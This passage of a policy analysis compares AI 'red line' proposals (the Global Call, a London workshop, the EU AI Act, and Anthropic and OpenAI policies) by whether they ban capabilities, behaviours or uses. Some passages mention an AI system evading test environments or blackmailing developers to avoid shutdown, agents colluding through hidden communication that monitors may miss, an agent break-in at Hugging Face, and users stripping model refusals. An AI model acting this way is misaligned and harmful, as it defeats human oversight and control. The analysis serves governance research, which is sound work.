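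A provider is responsible for foreseeable misuse that doesn't require "significant technical modification". If a user can remove the trained refusals from a downloadable model with a free program in an hour, it is debatable whether that modification is significant. The Commission may settle such points in guidelines. It issued guidelines on the original Article 5 bans in 2025, and it is consulting on draft guidelines for the new bans until January 8, 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026). Providers already have to comply with the new bans while the consultation is open.

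Enforcement is also split between the European Commission and national authorities. The European Union gave the Commission authority over AI systems that are part of very large online platforms, and over systems whose provider developed the underlying general-purpose model or belongs to the same corporate group as the model's developer. Grok would probably fall under the Commission on either ground. National authorities supervise most other providers and deployers. The Brussels Times reports that in late November, 81 members of the European Parliament warned that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still had no proper framework for enforcing the ban.

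### Why existing law favors bans on uses

Schwab and colleagues found that prohibitions are most common where lawmakers could extend existing laws. Most of these prohibitions concern manipulation, children's safety, or human rights and justice. In these areas, the law already forbids the underlying conduct, identifies who must obey and provides a way to enforce the rule. For example, a legislature can ban AI-generated abuse images by amending its criminal code. No comparable body of domestic law covers what software is able to do.

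Criminal liability usually depends on what a person did and with what intention, so amending criminal law is likely to produce a use prohibition. This limits the law's reach. In the United Kingdom, for example, all twelve binding provisions on general-purpose AI are in two statutes, one on online safety and one on crime and policing, and none places a duty on the developer of a general-purpose model. An electoral rule in Brazil likewise applies to whoever distributes synthetic campaign material, not to the company whose model produced it.

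Consumer law also tends to regulate conduct, because it deals with how businesses treat their customers. An expert told the researchers that Chile's consumer agency had recommended transparency about AI, and that chatbots on commercial websites there now identify themselves as AI despite early resistance from industry. The agency could make this recommendation without knowing how capable the chatbots were.

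Product-safety law is a partial exception, since it regulates goods before anyone gets hurt. The EU built much of the AI Act on that model, which is why Article 5 can apply to a seller. The terms "intended purpose" and "reasonably foreseeable misuse" in the nudification ban come from the same tradition, but they still tie the prohibition to what people will do with the product. An ability that could serve thousands of purposes, such as writing software, is hard to ban this way.

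The absence of cyber prohibitions is probably consistent with this account, because long-standing laws against hacking already cover criminals who use AI, so legislators had nothing to amend. Laws on sexual images more often needed changing to cover synthetic ones.

Those hacking laws do not make it illegal to release a system merely because it can hack. A government that wanted to ban such releases would need authority over the developer, a test of the system's hacking ability and a stated threshold for the ban. None of the 127 prohibitions defines such a threshold.

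## What the drafting record shows about coalition politics

The Global Call is the best test case for the coalition explanation because its organizers have publicly discussed why they wrote it as they did. If they mixed the kinds of prohibition to hold a coalition together, different groups should have asked for different kinds, and the organizers should have combined those requests in a text the groups accepted. There is some evidence that groups asked for different kinds, but much less that anyone bargained over them.

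### Who organized and signed the Global Call

The campaign's website lists Mark Nitzberg, the executive director of CHAI, as an organizer, along with the two organizations that run the campaign. Some of Segerie's colleagues thought they could build the coalition within ten days of the Paris AI summit in February 2025. Segerie expected it to take longer, but he later wrote that even his own estimate was too low by an order of magnitude.

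The signatories are unusually varied. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* lists 11 former heads of state and ministers, including Juan Manuel Santos of Colombia and Mary Robinson of Ireland, who was also UN High Commissioner for Human Rights. The head of Reporters Without Borders and the digital-rights organization Paradigm Initiative also signed, as did the campaign group PauseAI and researchers who worry about losing control of AI, such as Bengio and Roman Yampolskiy.

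Company staff signed too, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's chief information security officer, Jason Clinton. The Chinese developer Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, signed as an organization. Skeptics also signed. Gary Marcus has long argued that language models are less capable than their makers suggest, and Kate Crawford writes mainly about harms that AI already causes.

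The coalition's members have different concerns. In statements on the campaign's website, the journalist Maria Ressa warns of "epistemic chaos" and human rights violations, the historian Yuval Noah Harari warns that AI can escape human control, and Bengio objects to the race towards more autonomous systems. But none of them asks for a particular kind of prohibition, so their statements are weaker evidence of coalition politics than a record of rights groups asking for bans on uses and safety researchers asking for bans on capabilities would be.

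Supporters can also describe the same campaign differently. In *Setting clear red lines for AI is not about stifling innovation*, an interview for the civil-society alliance CIVICUS, Gabriel Wang of AI4NGO says advocates see red lines as a way of "preventing catastrophic misuse". His summary of the examples also includes systems that improve themselves without authorization. Misuse requires a person who uses AI badly, but the danger from these systems might not come from any user.

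### Why the letter names no red line

The campaign argues that red lines are feasible because they are the lowest common denominator among states. Governments that compete economically or militarily still share an interest in avoiding disasters that would cross their borders. If every government must agree, each new participant can remove an item, so the list should be short. The organizers went further and put no items in the letter.

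Segerie said that naming a specific red line would have been "likely suicidal for the whole project". The letter named none, partly to keep signatories and partly because the core team was unsure about the wording. Segerie thought that some versions would do more harm than good.

Segerie explained the coalition politics most clearly when a reader on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, complained that the letter didn't mention extinction risk. He replied that the team had hesitated over this for a long time, but decided against centering the message on extinction because it "would have prevented most of the heads of state and organizations from signing". The team wanted to build the broadest and most influential coalition possible.

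The organizers wrote about losing "meaningful human control" instead. Segerie described this as a precursor to most of the worst scenarios, including extinction. He said that advisers and early signatories had found it more concrete for policymakers and the public. He thought the drawbacks of adding the word "extinction" would have outweighed the benefits.

This is good evidence that the organizers chose some of their words to win support. However, Segerie was speaking to readers who wanted the word "extinction" included, so he had a reason to stress strategy and say less about any disagreement within the team over how likely extinction is. More importantly, the choice was about which danger to emphasize, and a campaign against either extinction or loss of control could ask for a ban on capabilities, behaviors or uses.

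The most persistent critic, who posts on LessWrong as habryka, objected to the lack of red lines. In *Charbel-Raphael's Shortform*, Segerie's page of short posts on the forum, habryka wrote that he was glad about the project overall but that "none of these lines seem very red to me". His example was Guterres's proposal at the UN Security Council that AI must never lower the barriers to acquiring prohibited weapons. Habryka argued that current systems have already crossed that line if any help at all counts.

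Segerie answered that this was Guterres's red line, not one the campaign had advocated. The reply is fair, but it also shows that when a campaign wins support for a principle before settling its content, others can supply their own red lines. Segerie reported that almost all members of the Security Council favored "AI regulation or setting red lines", but a government can favor regulation without wanting any unconditional ban.

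Habryka later became less confident that the project was good. He expected confusion and conflict because people thought they had signed up to very different things. He also invented three bad red lines, including one against AI systems that take water from places with shortages, and said he couldn't tell them apart from the campaign's examples. Segerie denied that the examples were generic but accepted that the broad wording might look vague or evasive and that later negotiations could be painful. He described the letter as a first step and the search for the best red lines as the second.

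*AI Red Lines: A Research Agenda* (2025), from the French Center for AI Safety, proposes two projects that would choose red lines based partly on who already agrees with them. One would look for AI capabilities that rival states themselves fear. The other would merge the leading companies' safety policies so that campaigners could say that "all major labs already support this minimum red line".

The agenda also warns against banning too early. OpenAI hesitated to release GPT-2, its 2019 language model, but the agenda says that a ban on models at the level of its successor, GPT-3, would probably have been a mistake. Campaigners who expect that they will sometimes be wrong have an honest reason to delay choosing their red lines.

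The search for agreement among states and companies leads mainly to capabilities here, because the agenda includes the question of which capabilities rivals fear and starts from companies' capability thresholds. A campaigner might choose capability prohibitions because companies have already written similar limits into their policies, as well as to satisfy safety researchers.

### When vague wording is constructive ambiguity

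A text is constructively ambiguous only if the parties left it vague on purpose. In *A Dictionary of Diplomacy*, G. R. Berridge and Alan James explain that such wording can hide negotiators' failure to settle a question while letting each side claim that it won something. Negotiators may also hope that the question will cause less trouble once shelved.

The Shanghai Communiqué of 1972 is a well-documented example of ambiguous wording that both sides could accept. The United States and China disagreed about Taiwan, whose government also claimed to be the government of China. The United States acknowledged that Chinese people on both sides of the Taiwan Strait maintained that there was one China and that Taiwan was part of it, and added that it "does not challenge that position". Beijing could present this as a concession, although Washington had not said it agreed. Henry Kissinger, who negotiated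 the text, wrote in his memoirs about the value of this ambiguity.

People can also sign the Global Call's letter while interpreting "meaningful human control" differently. A human rights lawyer might take it to mean that a person must review each decision to refuse someone asylum, while a safety researcher might take it to mean that people can still shut an AI system down. But by Segerie's account, the organizers chose the phrase because policymakers found it more concrete, not because it was vague.

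Leaving out a list of red lines is closer to postponing the decision. The two governments in Shanghai agreed on a sentence about the question they disputed, whereas the letter has no sentence on which systems or uses to ban. The campaign also openly acknowledges that it is postponing the definitions.

The mix of prohibitions appears in the examples in the FAQ, which the 300 signatories did not have to sign or negotiate. Arthur Grimonpont drafted the first version, and Niki Iliadis of The Future Society, Su Cizem and Tereza Zoumpalova revised it significantly. This small team looked for examples that could "command broad international consensus", so they may have anticipated what governments and rights groups would want, but that is different from a bargain in which one group accepts another's ban in return for its own.

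### The London session

The campaign's organizers began discussing specific red lines with a wider group soon after the launch. The best record of these discussions is from the London session of December 2025, part of a conference called the Athens Roundtable on AI and the Rule of Law. The 76 participants came from governments, companies, universities and civil society, and included staff of the OECD, UNESCO, national AI safety institutes and leading AI developers.

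Participants worked in facilitated groups to name AI risks they believed nobody should ever permit, and to consider whether governments would accept a red line and whether anyone could define and measure a breach. The resulting report covers seven domains, and the table classifies the main red lines in each by their wording.

| Domain | What the red lines forbid | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulation and children's safety | Encouraging self-harm or harm to others | Behavior |
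| | Deploying systems with superhuman persuasion | Capability |
| | Publicly deploying advanced systems able to generate child sexual abuse material | Capability |
| Loss of control | Systems updating themselves in real time | Behavior |
| | Giving advanced models access to their own hardware or to large financial services, and the models using it | Hybrid (use and behavior) |
| | Hidden communication | Behavior |
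| Weapons of mass destruction | Producing answers that could help malicious actors develop such weapons | Behavior |
| Cyber-offense | Deploying models capable of hidden communication | Capability |
| Critical infrastructure | Giving AI executive control of critical systems | Use |
| | Capability for hidden communication in models considered for infrastructure | Capability |
| Autonomous weapons and escalation | Attacks without meaningful human control, and weapons that cannot tell combatants from civilians | Hybrid (use and capability) |
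| | Systems able to launch nuclear weapons by themselves | Capability |
| Human rights and justice | Letting AI decide criminal sentences | Use |
| | Using AI for political surveillance | Use |

The drafting record gives the coalition explanation some support. The clearest prohibitions on uses are listed under human rights, and the items on loss of control mostly concern what systems do. But there are exceptions. One of the items on protecting children, a traditional concern of rights groups, bans a capability. The infrastructure items come from a fear of losing control but mainly restrict what operators may hand over to AI.

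The wording of the item on criminal sentences can also mislead. It begins "No AI should be able to define or decide", which sounds like a capability prohibition. Read literally, it would cover almost any chatbot, since a chatbot can suggest a prison term when someone describes a crime. The participants evidently meant that courts should not give AI the authority to set sentences.

The report's three bans on steganographic collusion, one on the conduct and two on the capability, are even less likely to have come from a bargain. Negotiators who had argued over the issue would probably have compared the versions and agreed on one wording. It seems more likely that people discussed collusion under several headings and nobody merged the results.

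There may still be a sensible reason for the difference. Under loss of control, the participants recommended monitoring models' written reasoning, which could help detect forbidden conduct. Under cyber-offense, the report describes hidden signals as nearly impossible to detect with conventional monitoring. Someone who doubts that monitoring will work has more reason to keep a capable model from release, though the report doesn't make this argument.

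Nobody can check who proposed which version. The session followed the Chatham House rule, under which participants may use what they hear but may not reveal who said it. Staff of The Future Society transcribed and anonymized the discussion, then analyzed it using software called deliberAIde. The choice between "communicate" and "be capable of communicating" might therefore have come from a participant or from someone summarizing the discussion afterwards.

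### Six recurring domains

The London workshop was one of six that the campaign counts in its first six months, along with one each in New York, Singapore and Delhi and two in Paris. The campaign reports that the same six domains "surfaced independently" at every workshop: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, offensive cyber capabilities, autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and children's safety.

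All six appear in the London report, which puts manipulation and children's safety under one heading. The report also covers critical infrastructure and human rights, which the campaign's list of recurring topics leaves out. The omission of human rights fits poorly with the simplest version of the coalition explanation, because organizers who were collecting an item for each constituency would have a strong reason to keep the heading that rights groups care about most.

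Keeping only the topics that came up everywhere is closer to the lowest-common-denominator argument, but the FAQ's examples still include mass surveillance and social scoring. The campaign seems to use the shared topics as evidence of consensus while giving negotiators a wider set of examples to consider.

The claim of independence also needs some caution, because the same campaign convened the workshops and had already warned of several of the six dangers in its letter. The Future Society describes the London groups as "curated", so the organizers helped decide whose concerns would surface. People who accept an invitation to discuss AI red lines are also more likely to support them. And even if everyone at a workshop named cyberattacks as a danger, they could still disagree about whether to prohibit hacking by AI systems, systems capable of hacking, or people's misuse of those systems.

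### What a wider group of experts accepted

A survey from before the campaign gives a better idea of what people outside the campaign's meetings will accept. For *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), Schuett, Choi and colleagues asked experts about 98 statements in September and October 2024. The researchers worked at the University of Oxford, the OECD and the Centre for the Governance of AI. They invited 379 people, mostly from an OECD network of AI experts, and 166 took part. Those who gave their sector were divided fairly evenly between academia, government, business and civil society.

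The researchers defined a red line as a threshold based on unacceptable capabilities "regardless of mitigations", while a capability threshold took into account whether safeguards were adequate. Their red line is therefore what this report calls a capability prohibition. Participants rated each statement from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), and the table shows the average scores.

| Statement | Red lines | Capability thresholds |
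|---|---|---|
| This type of threshold should exist. | 1.01 | 1.13 |
| It should determine whether to pause development. | 0.93 | 0.50 |
| It should determine whether to withdraw or shut down a deployed system. | 1.07 | 0.71 |
| A company whose system exceeds it should notify an independent public body. | 1.35 | 1.16 |
| The company should pause development and deployment. | 1.27 | 0.83 |

The statements in the last row differ slightly, because under the one on capability thresholds a company would pause only if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. Even so, participants supported both types of threshold to a similar degree and wanted stronger action after a company crossed a red line. Their support for a pause, at 1.27, is well above the midpoint of the scale, but if the pause ends when the system no longer exceeds the limit, the company could continue with a weaker system.

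The researchers single out five statements on which people from the private sector differed most clearly from other participants. Businesspeople were less willing, for instance, to have companies notify a public body when they exceed a capability threshold. None of the five statements concerns red lines, though we might expect companies to resist these red lines more than everyone else if different constituencies wanted different kinds of prohibition.

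This is only modest evidence against the coalition explanation. The researchers didn't ask participants to choose between banning a capability, a behavior and a use, so participants might have liked a ban on uses as much or more. The researchers also warn that asking so many questions about thresholds may have suggested that thresholds are desirable. More than half of the people invited did not take part, and they may have been less interested in setting limits than those who did.

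The survey is also slightly inconsistent. It reprints the five Beijing red lines as its example of red lines, although the item on power seeking forbids actions and therefore doesn't fit the survey's own definition. It notes that no definition of red lines is universally accepted. Specialists in thresholds wrote the survey and had no coalition to hold together, yet their table of definitions still includes a behavior prohibition among the capabilities.

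### What human rights advocates asked for

In 2026, human rights groups asked for more than prohibitions on uses, which the coalition explanation assumes are their main demand. Global Partners Digital's *Drawing the Line* (2026), published just before the UN dialogue in Geneva, calls for prohibitions on AI "systems and uses". It distinguishes harms that better design or oversight can reduce from harms inherent in a system's purpose, for which no safeguard is enough. A rule based on purpose is closest to a use prohibition, but the organization also asks the UN's scientific panel on AI to gather evidence on high-risk capabilities and wants companies to build red lines into their products.

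Rights groups discussed red lines in Geneva on July 8, 2026, at a meeting of 180 people from civil society, universities, governments and industry. Two civil-society coalitions and the UN human rights office organized the meeting. According to Global Network Initiative's *Governing AI Together* (2026), participants wanted the red lines to be based on human rights law and to focus on "uses, applications, or characteristics" of AI that cannot be reconciled with people's rights. They asked for prohibitions or moratoriums on these.

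The word "characteristics" extends the demand to AI systems themselves, but the summary doesn't specify whether it covers what a system can do, how it behaves or how its developers built it. Participants also argued that scale can make an application unacceptable, as when surveillance covers a whole population, and a rule based on scale would depend partly on an outcome. At another session that day, on human rights in AI governance, participants asked for developer obligations on controllability, which AI safety researchers also want.

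Other rights experts phrase limits on use as limits on systems. ReliefWeb, a UN information service, quotes an expert named Jakulevičienė urging states to set clear red lines on "AI systems that are fundamentally incompatible with human rights". Her examples, starting with real-time remote identification, are systems used for particular purposes. The same camera and software might be acceptable for another purpose, so the ban would mainly restrict what the police or another operator does with them.

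Türk's speech in September 2026 is the strongest evidence against a neat division between constituencies. In the United Nations' *HRC63* (2026), he shares the concern of "industry insiders" that advanced AI could threaten humanity's existence, though as UN High Commissioner for Human Rights he might have been expected to concentrate on surveillance and discrimination. He asks the countries that host AI, and those in its supply chains, to agree on red lines, and calls for independent verification.

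Türk's main example was an AI system that escapes its testing environment or blackmails developers to avoid being switched off. These are behaviors, but he concluded that such a system is "too powerful", which suggests the problem is its capability. A system that could escape but never tried to would fall outside his example, though it might still be too powerful. Stanciuc wrote that the remark was about capability thresholds, although she also wrote that he wanted red lines on what AI should never be permitted to do.

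Türk also called for a ban on weapons "that can take lives without human involvement". That wording would prohibit a drone with an autonomous mode even if an army never used that mode, whereas the Global Call's example concerns the deployment and use of such weapons. He spoke after reports that autonomous Russian drones had killed three Ukrainians, so he may have cared more about attacks than about the exact scope of a ban.

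The timing probably matters, because the demands of 2026 are an unreliable guide to what each group wanted when the organizers first drafted their examples in 2025. Citizen Digital's *AI could pose 'existential' risk to humanity, UN rights chief warns* (2026) reports that Türk's spokeswoman referred to the July break-in by a swarm of OpenAI agents at Hugging Face, an online platform for sharing AI models. Events like this can give a human rights official and a safety researcher the same concern without any bargain between them. Campaigns such as the Global Call may also have spread safety researchers' ideas among rights advocates by then.

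### The same mixture in a narrower group

The Beijing scientists combined capability and behavior prohibitions eighteen months before the Global Call. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* reports that the Beijing Academy of AI, a research institute, helped host their meeting. The gathering was much narrower than the later campaign, and its organizers did not need support from former presidents or press-freedom groups.

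But the two groups overlap. Bengio, Hinton, Russell, Yao, Zhang and Zeng signed both the Beijing statement and the Global Call, and the academy and FAR.AI also signed the Call. So the campaign could have taken its mix of capabilities and behaviors from the scientists.

The Global Call's broader coalition may help explain why it added prohibitions on uses. The Beijing list contained no plain use prohibitions, while the Global Call launched with three, on nuclear command, autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. But experts could also combine use prohibitions with another kind without running a mass campaign, as the council that wrote for the World Economic Forum had done in March 2025. The council said it included both kinds because they need different enforcement.

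A simpler explanation is that the mix came from the texts the FAQ borrowed from. The two examples it credits to governments, on nuclear command and mass surveillance, prohibit uses, while the two it credits to scientists and civil society, on self-replication and termination, prohibit capabilities. The organizers wanted to show governments that they were not "starting from scratch", so they had good reason to reuse red lines that already had supporters. Reusing them is a form of coalition politics, but it doesn't require anyone to have bargained over whether a red line should cover a capability, a behavior or a use.

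## Whether the mixture shows confusion or layered design

The Global Call borrowed many of its examples, but its organizers may still have had a good reason to keep different kinds of prohibition in one list. A regulator can test for a capability before release, watch for a behavior while a system is running, and punish a use afterwards, so each kind of ban may catch cases the others miss.

The World Economic Forum contributors made a similar argument about safety engineering. They recommended designing systems to stay within the red lines and, as nuclear and aviation engineers do, adding built-in safeguards in case the developer's argument for safety is wrong. But these are two ways of protecting a single prohibition on behavior, whereas a layered list would separately forbid the ability, the act and the human purpose.

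### Biological weapons at three levels

Suppose a government wants to stop terrorists from making a dangerous virus with AI. It could forbid developers to release any model that can guide a novice through the work. Before release, testers would remove the model's safeguards and measure how much it helps. This ban doesn't depend on the model's refusals, which users might later bypass. It fails if the testers underestimate the model, or if users connect it to better laboratory software after release. It also denies the model to vaccine researchers.

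The government could also forbid AI systems to give anyone the instructions. The OECD guest post gives the example of requiring systems to refuse, by design, all requests for help with biological weapons. Such a rule covers models whose abilities the testers missed. Providers can enforce it with filters and by searching their logs, but logs don't help once someone has downloaded a model, and a patient user can split a forbidden request into many that look harmless.

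A use prohibition would apply to the terrorists themselves. Prosecutors could charge someone who bought equipment and asked three weak chatbots for help, even if none of them helped. But prison won't deter an attacker who expects to die, and if the police learn of the plot only when people fall ill, the ban has failed in its main purpose.

Layers help most when they fail for different reasons. Suppose, for illustration, that tests miss 20 percent of dangerous models, safeguards fail against 10 percent of dangerous requests, and the police fail to stop half of the people who get help. If these failures are independent, the share of plots that get past all three is 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.01, or one in a hundred. But if users can download the models that the tests missed and strip out their refusals, the safeguards stop nobody, and the share rises to 0.2 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.1, ten times as high.

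Much of the prohibition on use already exists, because treaties and criminal laws forbid biological weapons however they are made. The Future Society reports that several participants in London wanted to apply existing weapons treaties to AI through court rulings instead of negotiating new treaties that might be weaker.

This suggests a good defense of the lists. The Beijing scientists may have left out uses because the law already punishes terrorists and hackers. The Global Call's examples include mass surveillance and the delegation of nuclear launches to AI, which international law covers much less. If so, the lists add to existing law, and nobody should expect them to contain every layer. However, the campaign also lists child sexual abuse material, which many countries already punish people for making, and the organizers didn't give this reason when they explained their examples.

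### What a layered list would contain

Four features would distinguish a layered list from one that merely contains several kinds of ban:

- separate bans on the same hazard at each level where a ban would help;
- an order of precedence, for systems that pass at one level and fail at another;
- cross-references, so that a breach of one ban leads somebody to check the others;
- a trigger for each layer, such as a test score, a logged act or a criminal complaint.

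The order of precedence between capability and behavior prohibitions is easy to overlook. A model that could help make a virus but reliably refuses would violate the capability prohibition and comply with the behavior prohibition. If the capability prohibition takes precedence, the model is still prohibited even though it refuses. If reliable refusals are enough to permit the model, the capability prohibition is really a threshold that triggers safeguards.

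The table follows five hazards through four lists, classified by wording.

| Hazard | IDAIS, Beijing | World Economic Forum | *Global Call for AI Red Lines* | The Future Society, London |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-replication | Capability | Behavior | Capability | No ban |
| Weapons assistance | Capability and behavior | Behavior and use | Behavior | Behavior |
| Cyberattack | Capability and outcome | Behavior | Capability | No ban on attacks |
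| Impersonation | No ban | Behavior | Behavior, listed as a use | No ban |
| Mass persuasion | No ban | No ban | Capability and use | Capability |

Together, the four lists contain most of the layers for weapons, but no single list has separate bans on any of the five hazards at two levels. Where a cell contains two kinds of prohibition, both belong to one item. Combining two kinds in one item can even weaken the protection. The Global Call's persuasion example, for instance, applies only if a system has the ability and people also misuse it.

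The London column has surprising gaps. Participants worried about AI systems that copy themselves, but none of the resulting red lines forbids self-copying. Their red lines on cyber-offense ban models capable of hidden communication and limit AI access to sensitive data, but don't ban cyberattacks. A planner who worked through each hazard level by level would probably have noticed these gaps.

The lists differ most visibly in how they classify impersonation. The World Economic Forum contributors require AI systems to disclose that they are not human, which makes impersonation a matter of design. The Global Call lists it under uses, which suggests that the main problem is people who deceive others with AI. A government that followed the Forum contributors would probably check a chatbot before release, while one that followed the Global Call's heading might wait until a fraud occurred and then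 prosecute the person behind it.

The OECD guest post is the best evidence that someone in this field layered bans on purpose, because it pairs a use rule on surveillance with a behavior rule. The use rule explicitly allows for a system that is technically capable of surveillance, so the post's writers had noticed the difference between capability and use.

The post's two rules on impersonation are less clearly layered, because they cover different acts and neither backs up the other. If a campaign worker has an AI imitate a rival politician's voice in a call labeled as AI-generated, the worker breaks the use rule, but the system has not claimed to be human. If a customer service bot calls itself a person without being told to, only the behavior rule applies. Together the rules cover more deception than either would alone.

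The second table shows which lists have the other features. It includes separate bans on any hazard, not just the five above.

| List | Hazards with separate bans at two levels | Cross-references | Triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDAIS | None | The deception item refers to the other four | Early-warning thresholds, added six months later |
| World Economic Forum | None | None | Automatic shutdown when monitoring detects a breach |
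| *Global Call for AI Red Lines* | None | None | None |
| The Future Society | Hidden communication; autonomous weapons | None | Stricter limits at capability milestones, not yet defined |
| OECD guest post | Surveillance; partly impersonation | None | Redesign if a developer cannot prove compliance |

None of the five has an order of precedence. The triggers mostly come from enforcement plans, not from the red lines themselves. The Global Call's organizers also discuss enforcement, but they divide it by institution. A treaty would harmonize the rules, governments would license and audit systems and punish violations, and an international body would verify compliance. They don't specify which institution would handle a capability, a behavior or a use.

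The Future Society comes closest to connecting the layers over time. Its staff want governments to use reports of AI incidents to enforce existing red lines, refine them and identify new ones. A series of break-ins by AI agents could then lead to a stricter limit on what developers may release. But this is a plan for revising the list, so it can't explain how the current list became mixed.

Even a short statement or an FAQ could have explained in one sentence that the capability ban comes first and the behavior ban is a backup. The lists' drafters don't seem to have planned the bans as layers, though someone could still arrange them that way.

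### Companies connect the layers but allow the capability

Leading AI companies have connected capabilities, behaviors and uses more carefully than the drafters of the lists did. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July, pairs each "capability or usage threshold" with safeguards. A model crosses the lower weapons threshold if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, make and deploy a chemical or biological weapon that could cause catastrophic damage.

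Anthropic recommends that the developer of such a model make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. This would probably require restricting the model's behavior or acting quickly against customers who violate the usage policy, as well as guarding against theft of the model. The model's capability therefore triggers controls on its behavior and use.

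A higher threshold covers models that could replace the specialists, perhaps a few hundred worldwide, whose scarcity is now the main barrier to developing novel weapons. At that level, Anthropic recommends safeguards that hold against well-funded teams as well as novices.

Anthropic's policy also recommends a rough order for using evidence about capability and behavior. For AI systems that people rely on heavily in sensitive settings, a developer might at first only need to show that the system is incapable of serious sabotage. As that becomes harder to show, the developer would also rely on monitoring, restricted access and evidence that the system lacks the propensity to deceive or sabotage. None of the lists explains such an order.

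However, a model may cross all of these thresholds if its safeguards are good enough. The recommendations are for the whole industry, and Anthropic writes that it cannot commit to following them unilaterally. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the Centre for the Governance of AI, the company had earlier committed to pause development and deployment if it could not implement adequate safeguards before the next capability level. Anthropic dropped that approach in February 2026, arguing that if a careful developer stopped alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. That is a serious argument for an international rule, but the change leaves the company's own policy further from a red line than before.

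Anthropic's threshold for automated research is harder to classify. A company crosses it if its models could replace all of its research staff at a competitive cost, or if it observes or expects twice the normal rate of AI progress and automation plausibly accounts for much of the increase. Doubling the rate means making two years of normal progress in one, so if models normally improve by the equivalent of a ninefold increase in computation each year, the doubled rate would be 81-fold (9 × 9).

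*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic determined in November that it had met this threshold because of what it expected from future models. A day earlier, the company had published an assessment, which it called uncertain, that its newest released model did not meet the threshold. The two judgments are compatible because the threshold can depend on a trend across a company's research as well as on what one model can do. For the same reason, the threshold doesn't fit neatly into any of the usual kinds of red line.

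At the end of November, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). The company's plan for the automated research threshold listed security research, logging, alignment tests, attempts to break the company's own safeguards, and public risk reports, but did not require a pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), calls for legislation with "speed limits" to prevent full recursive self-improvement. A speed limit could allow self-improvement slow enough to control, unlike the Beijing ban on systems able to improve themselves.

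OpenAI's model Astra has reached a threshold that the Global Call cites as an early red line. In mid-August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that the upcoming model might meet the company's critical threshold for cyber capability, and in September *Path to Astra* confirmed that it did. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI responded by strengthening the safeguards for Astra's release, whereas a strict capability prohibition would have ruled out releasing it.

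The company was also rewriting its framework at the time, as Constantin (2026) reported in August in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. According to Koessler and colleagues, one argument for thresholds is that a limit set in advance can stop companies from deciding afterwards that a risk is acceptable, which they have strong incentives to do. Rewriting the rules as a model approaches the limit weakens that protection, even if the new rules turn out to be stricter.

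In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out a "defense in depth" for three stages of a model's life. During research, the company contains models in isolated test environments. When staff begin to use a model, the company tests its alignment and closely monitors its behavior. After release, it also guards against misuse by customers. The second and third stages correspond roughly to behavior and use, while containment is a way to manage a capability. Constantin puts the overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20 percent of compute, so a company under commercial pressure has a reason to omit a layer unless a regulator requires it.

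### The EU assigns hazards to different rules

The European Union also uses different kinds of rules for different purposes. Article 5 of the AI Act bans listed practices, while separate duties apply to developers of the most capable general-purpose models. Koessler and colleagues summarize these duties as evaluating the models, assessing and mitigating systemic risks, reporting serious incidents, and protecting the models and their infrastructure from cyberattacks.

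But the EU mostly applies these rules to different hazards, whereas a layered design would apply several rules to the same hazard. Article 5 has no specific ban on using AI to make biological weapons, so the EU relies on developers' duties and ordinary criminal law. For social scoring, it relies mainly on Article 5's ban. The newer ban on nudification systems is more layered, because it covers both a provider's missing safeguards and a deployer's purpose.

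The links between the two sets of rules are also weak. A developer's report of a serious incident does not add a practice to Article 5, which lawmakers have to amend. The EU's code of practice for developers calls for "state of the art" risk modeling, but Jackson and colleagues say there is no agreement on what that is. Regulators therefore lack a common method for deciding when a danger they manage has become serious enough to ban.

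### What research on thresholds adds

Researchers who study thresholds explain more clearly why different kinds of limits belong together. Koessler and colleagues use training computation only as an easy first filter to select models for closer examination, and they describe how a company could derive its capability thresholds from risk thresholds.

To do this, a company would decide how much risk is acceptable, trace how a model could contribute to harm, and then find the level of ability at which the risk would exceed the limit. Companies that don't estimate how likely harm is can set thresholds too strictly, because attackers may lack access to the model or society may have built up its defenses.

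Koessler and colleagues also describe how other industries combine prohibition with risk management. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year, and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Many industries require companies to reduce risks in between as far as is reasonably practicable. For AI, the upper limit would be a red line, and safeguards would deal with the risks below it.

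The OECD guest post recommends a similar method for defining a forbidden behavior. Regulators would first identify clearly acceptable and clearly unacceptable conduct, then use case studies to narrow the gray area between them. For power seeking, the post suggests banning actions that substantially increase an AI system's capability to achieve its goals. This bans an act but defines it by the capability it produces, so even a careful drafter may need to combine behavior and capability in one item.

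This research supports combining thresholds, but it does not fully justify the mixture in the red-line lists. Computation, capability and risk are ways of judging how dangerous a model is. Crossing a threshold for any of them can trigger a ban on release, but no such threshold by itself prohibits a particular behavior by a system or a particular use by a person.

Jackson and colleagues discuss both intolerable risks that regulators could measure and applications that governments ban outright, such as the practices the EU prohibits. They also describe research that would require firm guarantees against categorically unacceptable events and use probabilities for everything else.

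For cyberattacks, they discuss a proposal to represent a model's abilities, its safeguards and its targets' defenses in a network of linked probabilities. The resulting estimate could trigger a pause or an audit. Such a network could help drafters check whether one layer would make up for the failure of another, as in the example of the virus. But it is hard to build because the number of estimates can grow exponentially with the number of conditions. If an event depends on ten yes-or-no conditions, experts have to estimate its probability for 2<sup>10</sup>, or 1,024, combinations.

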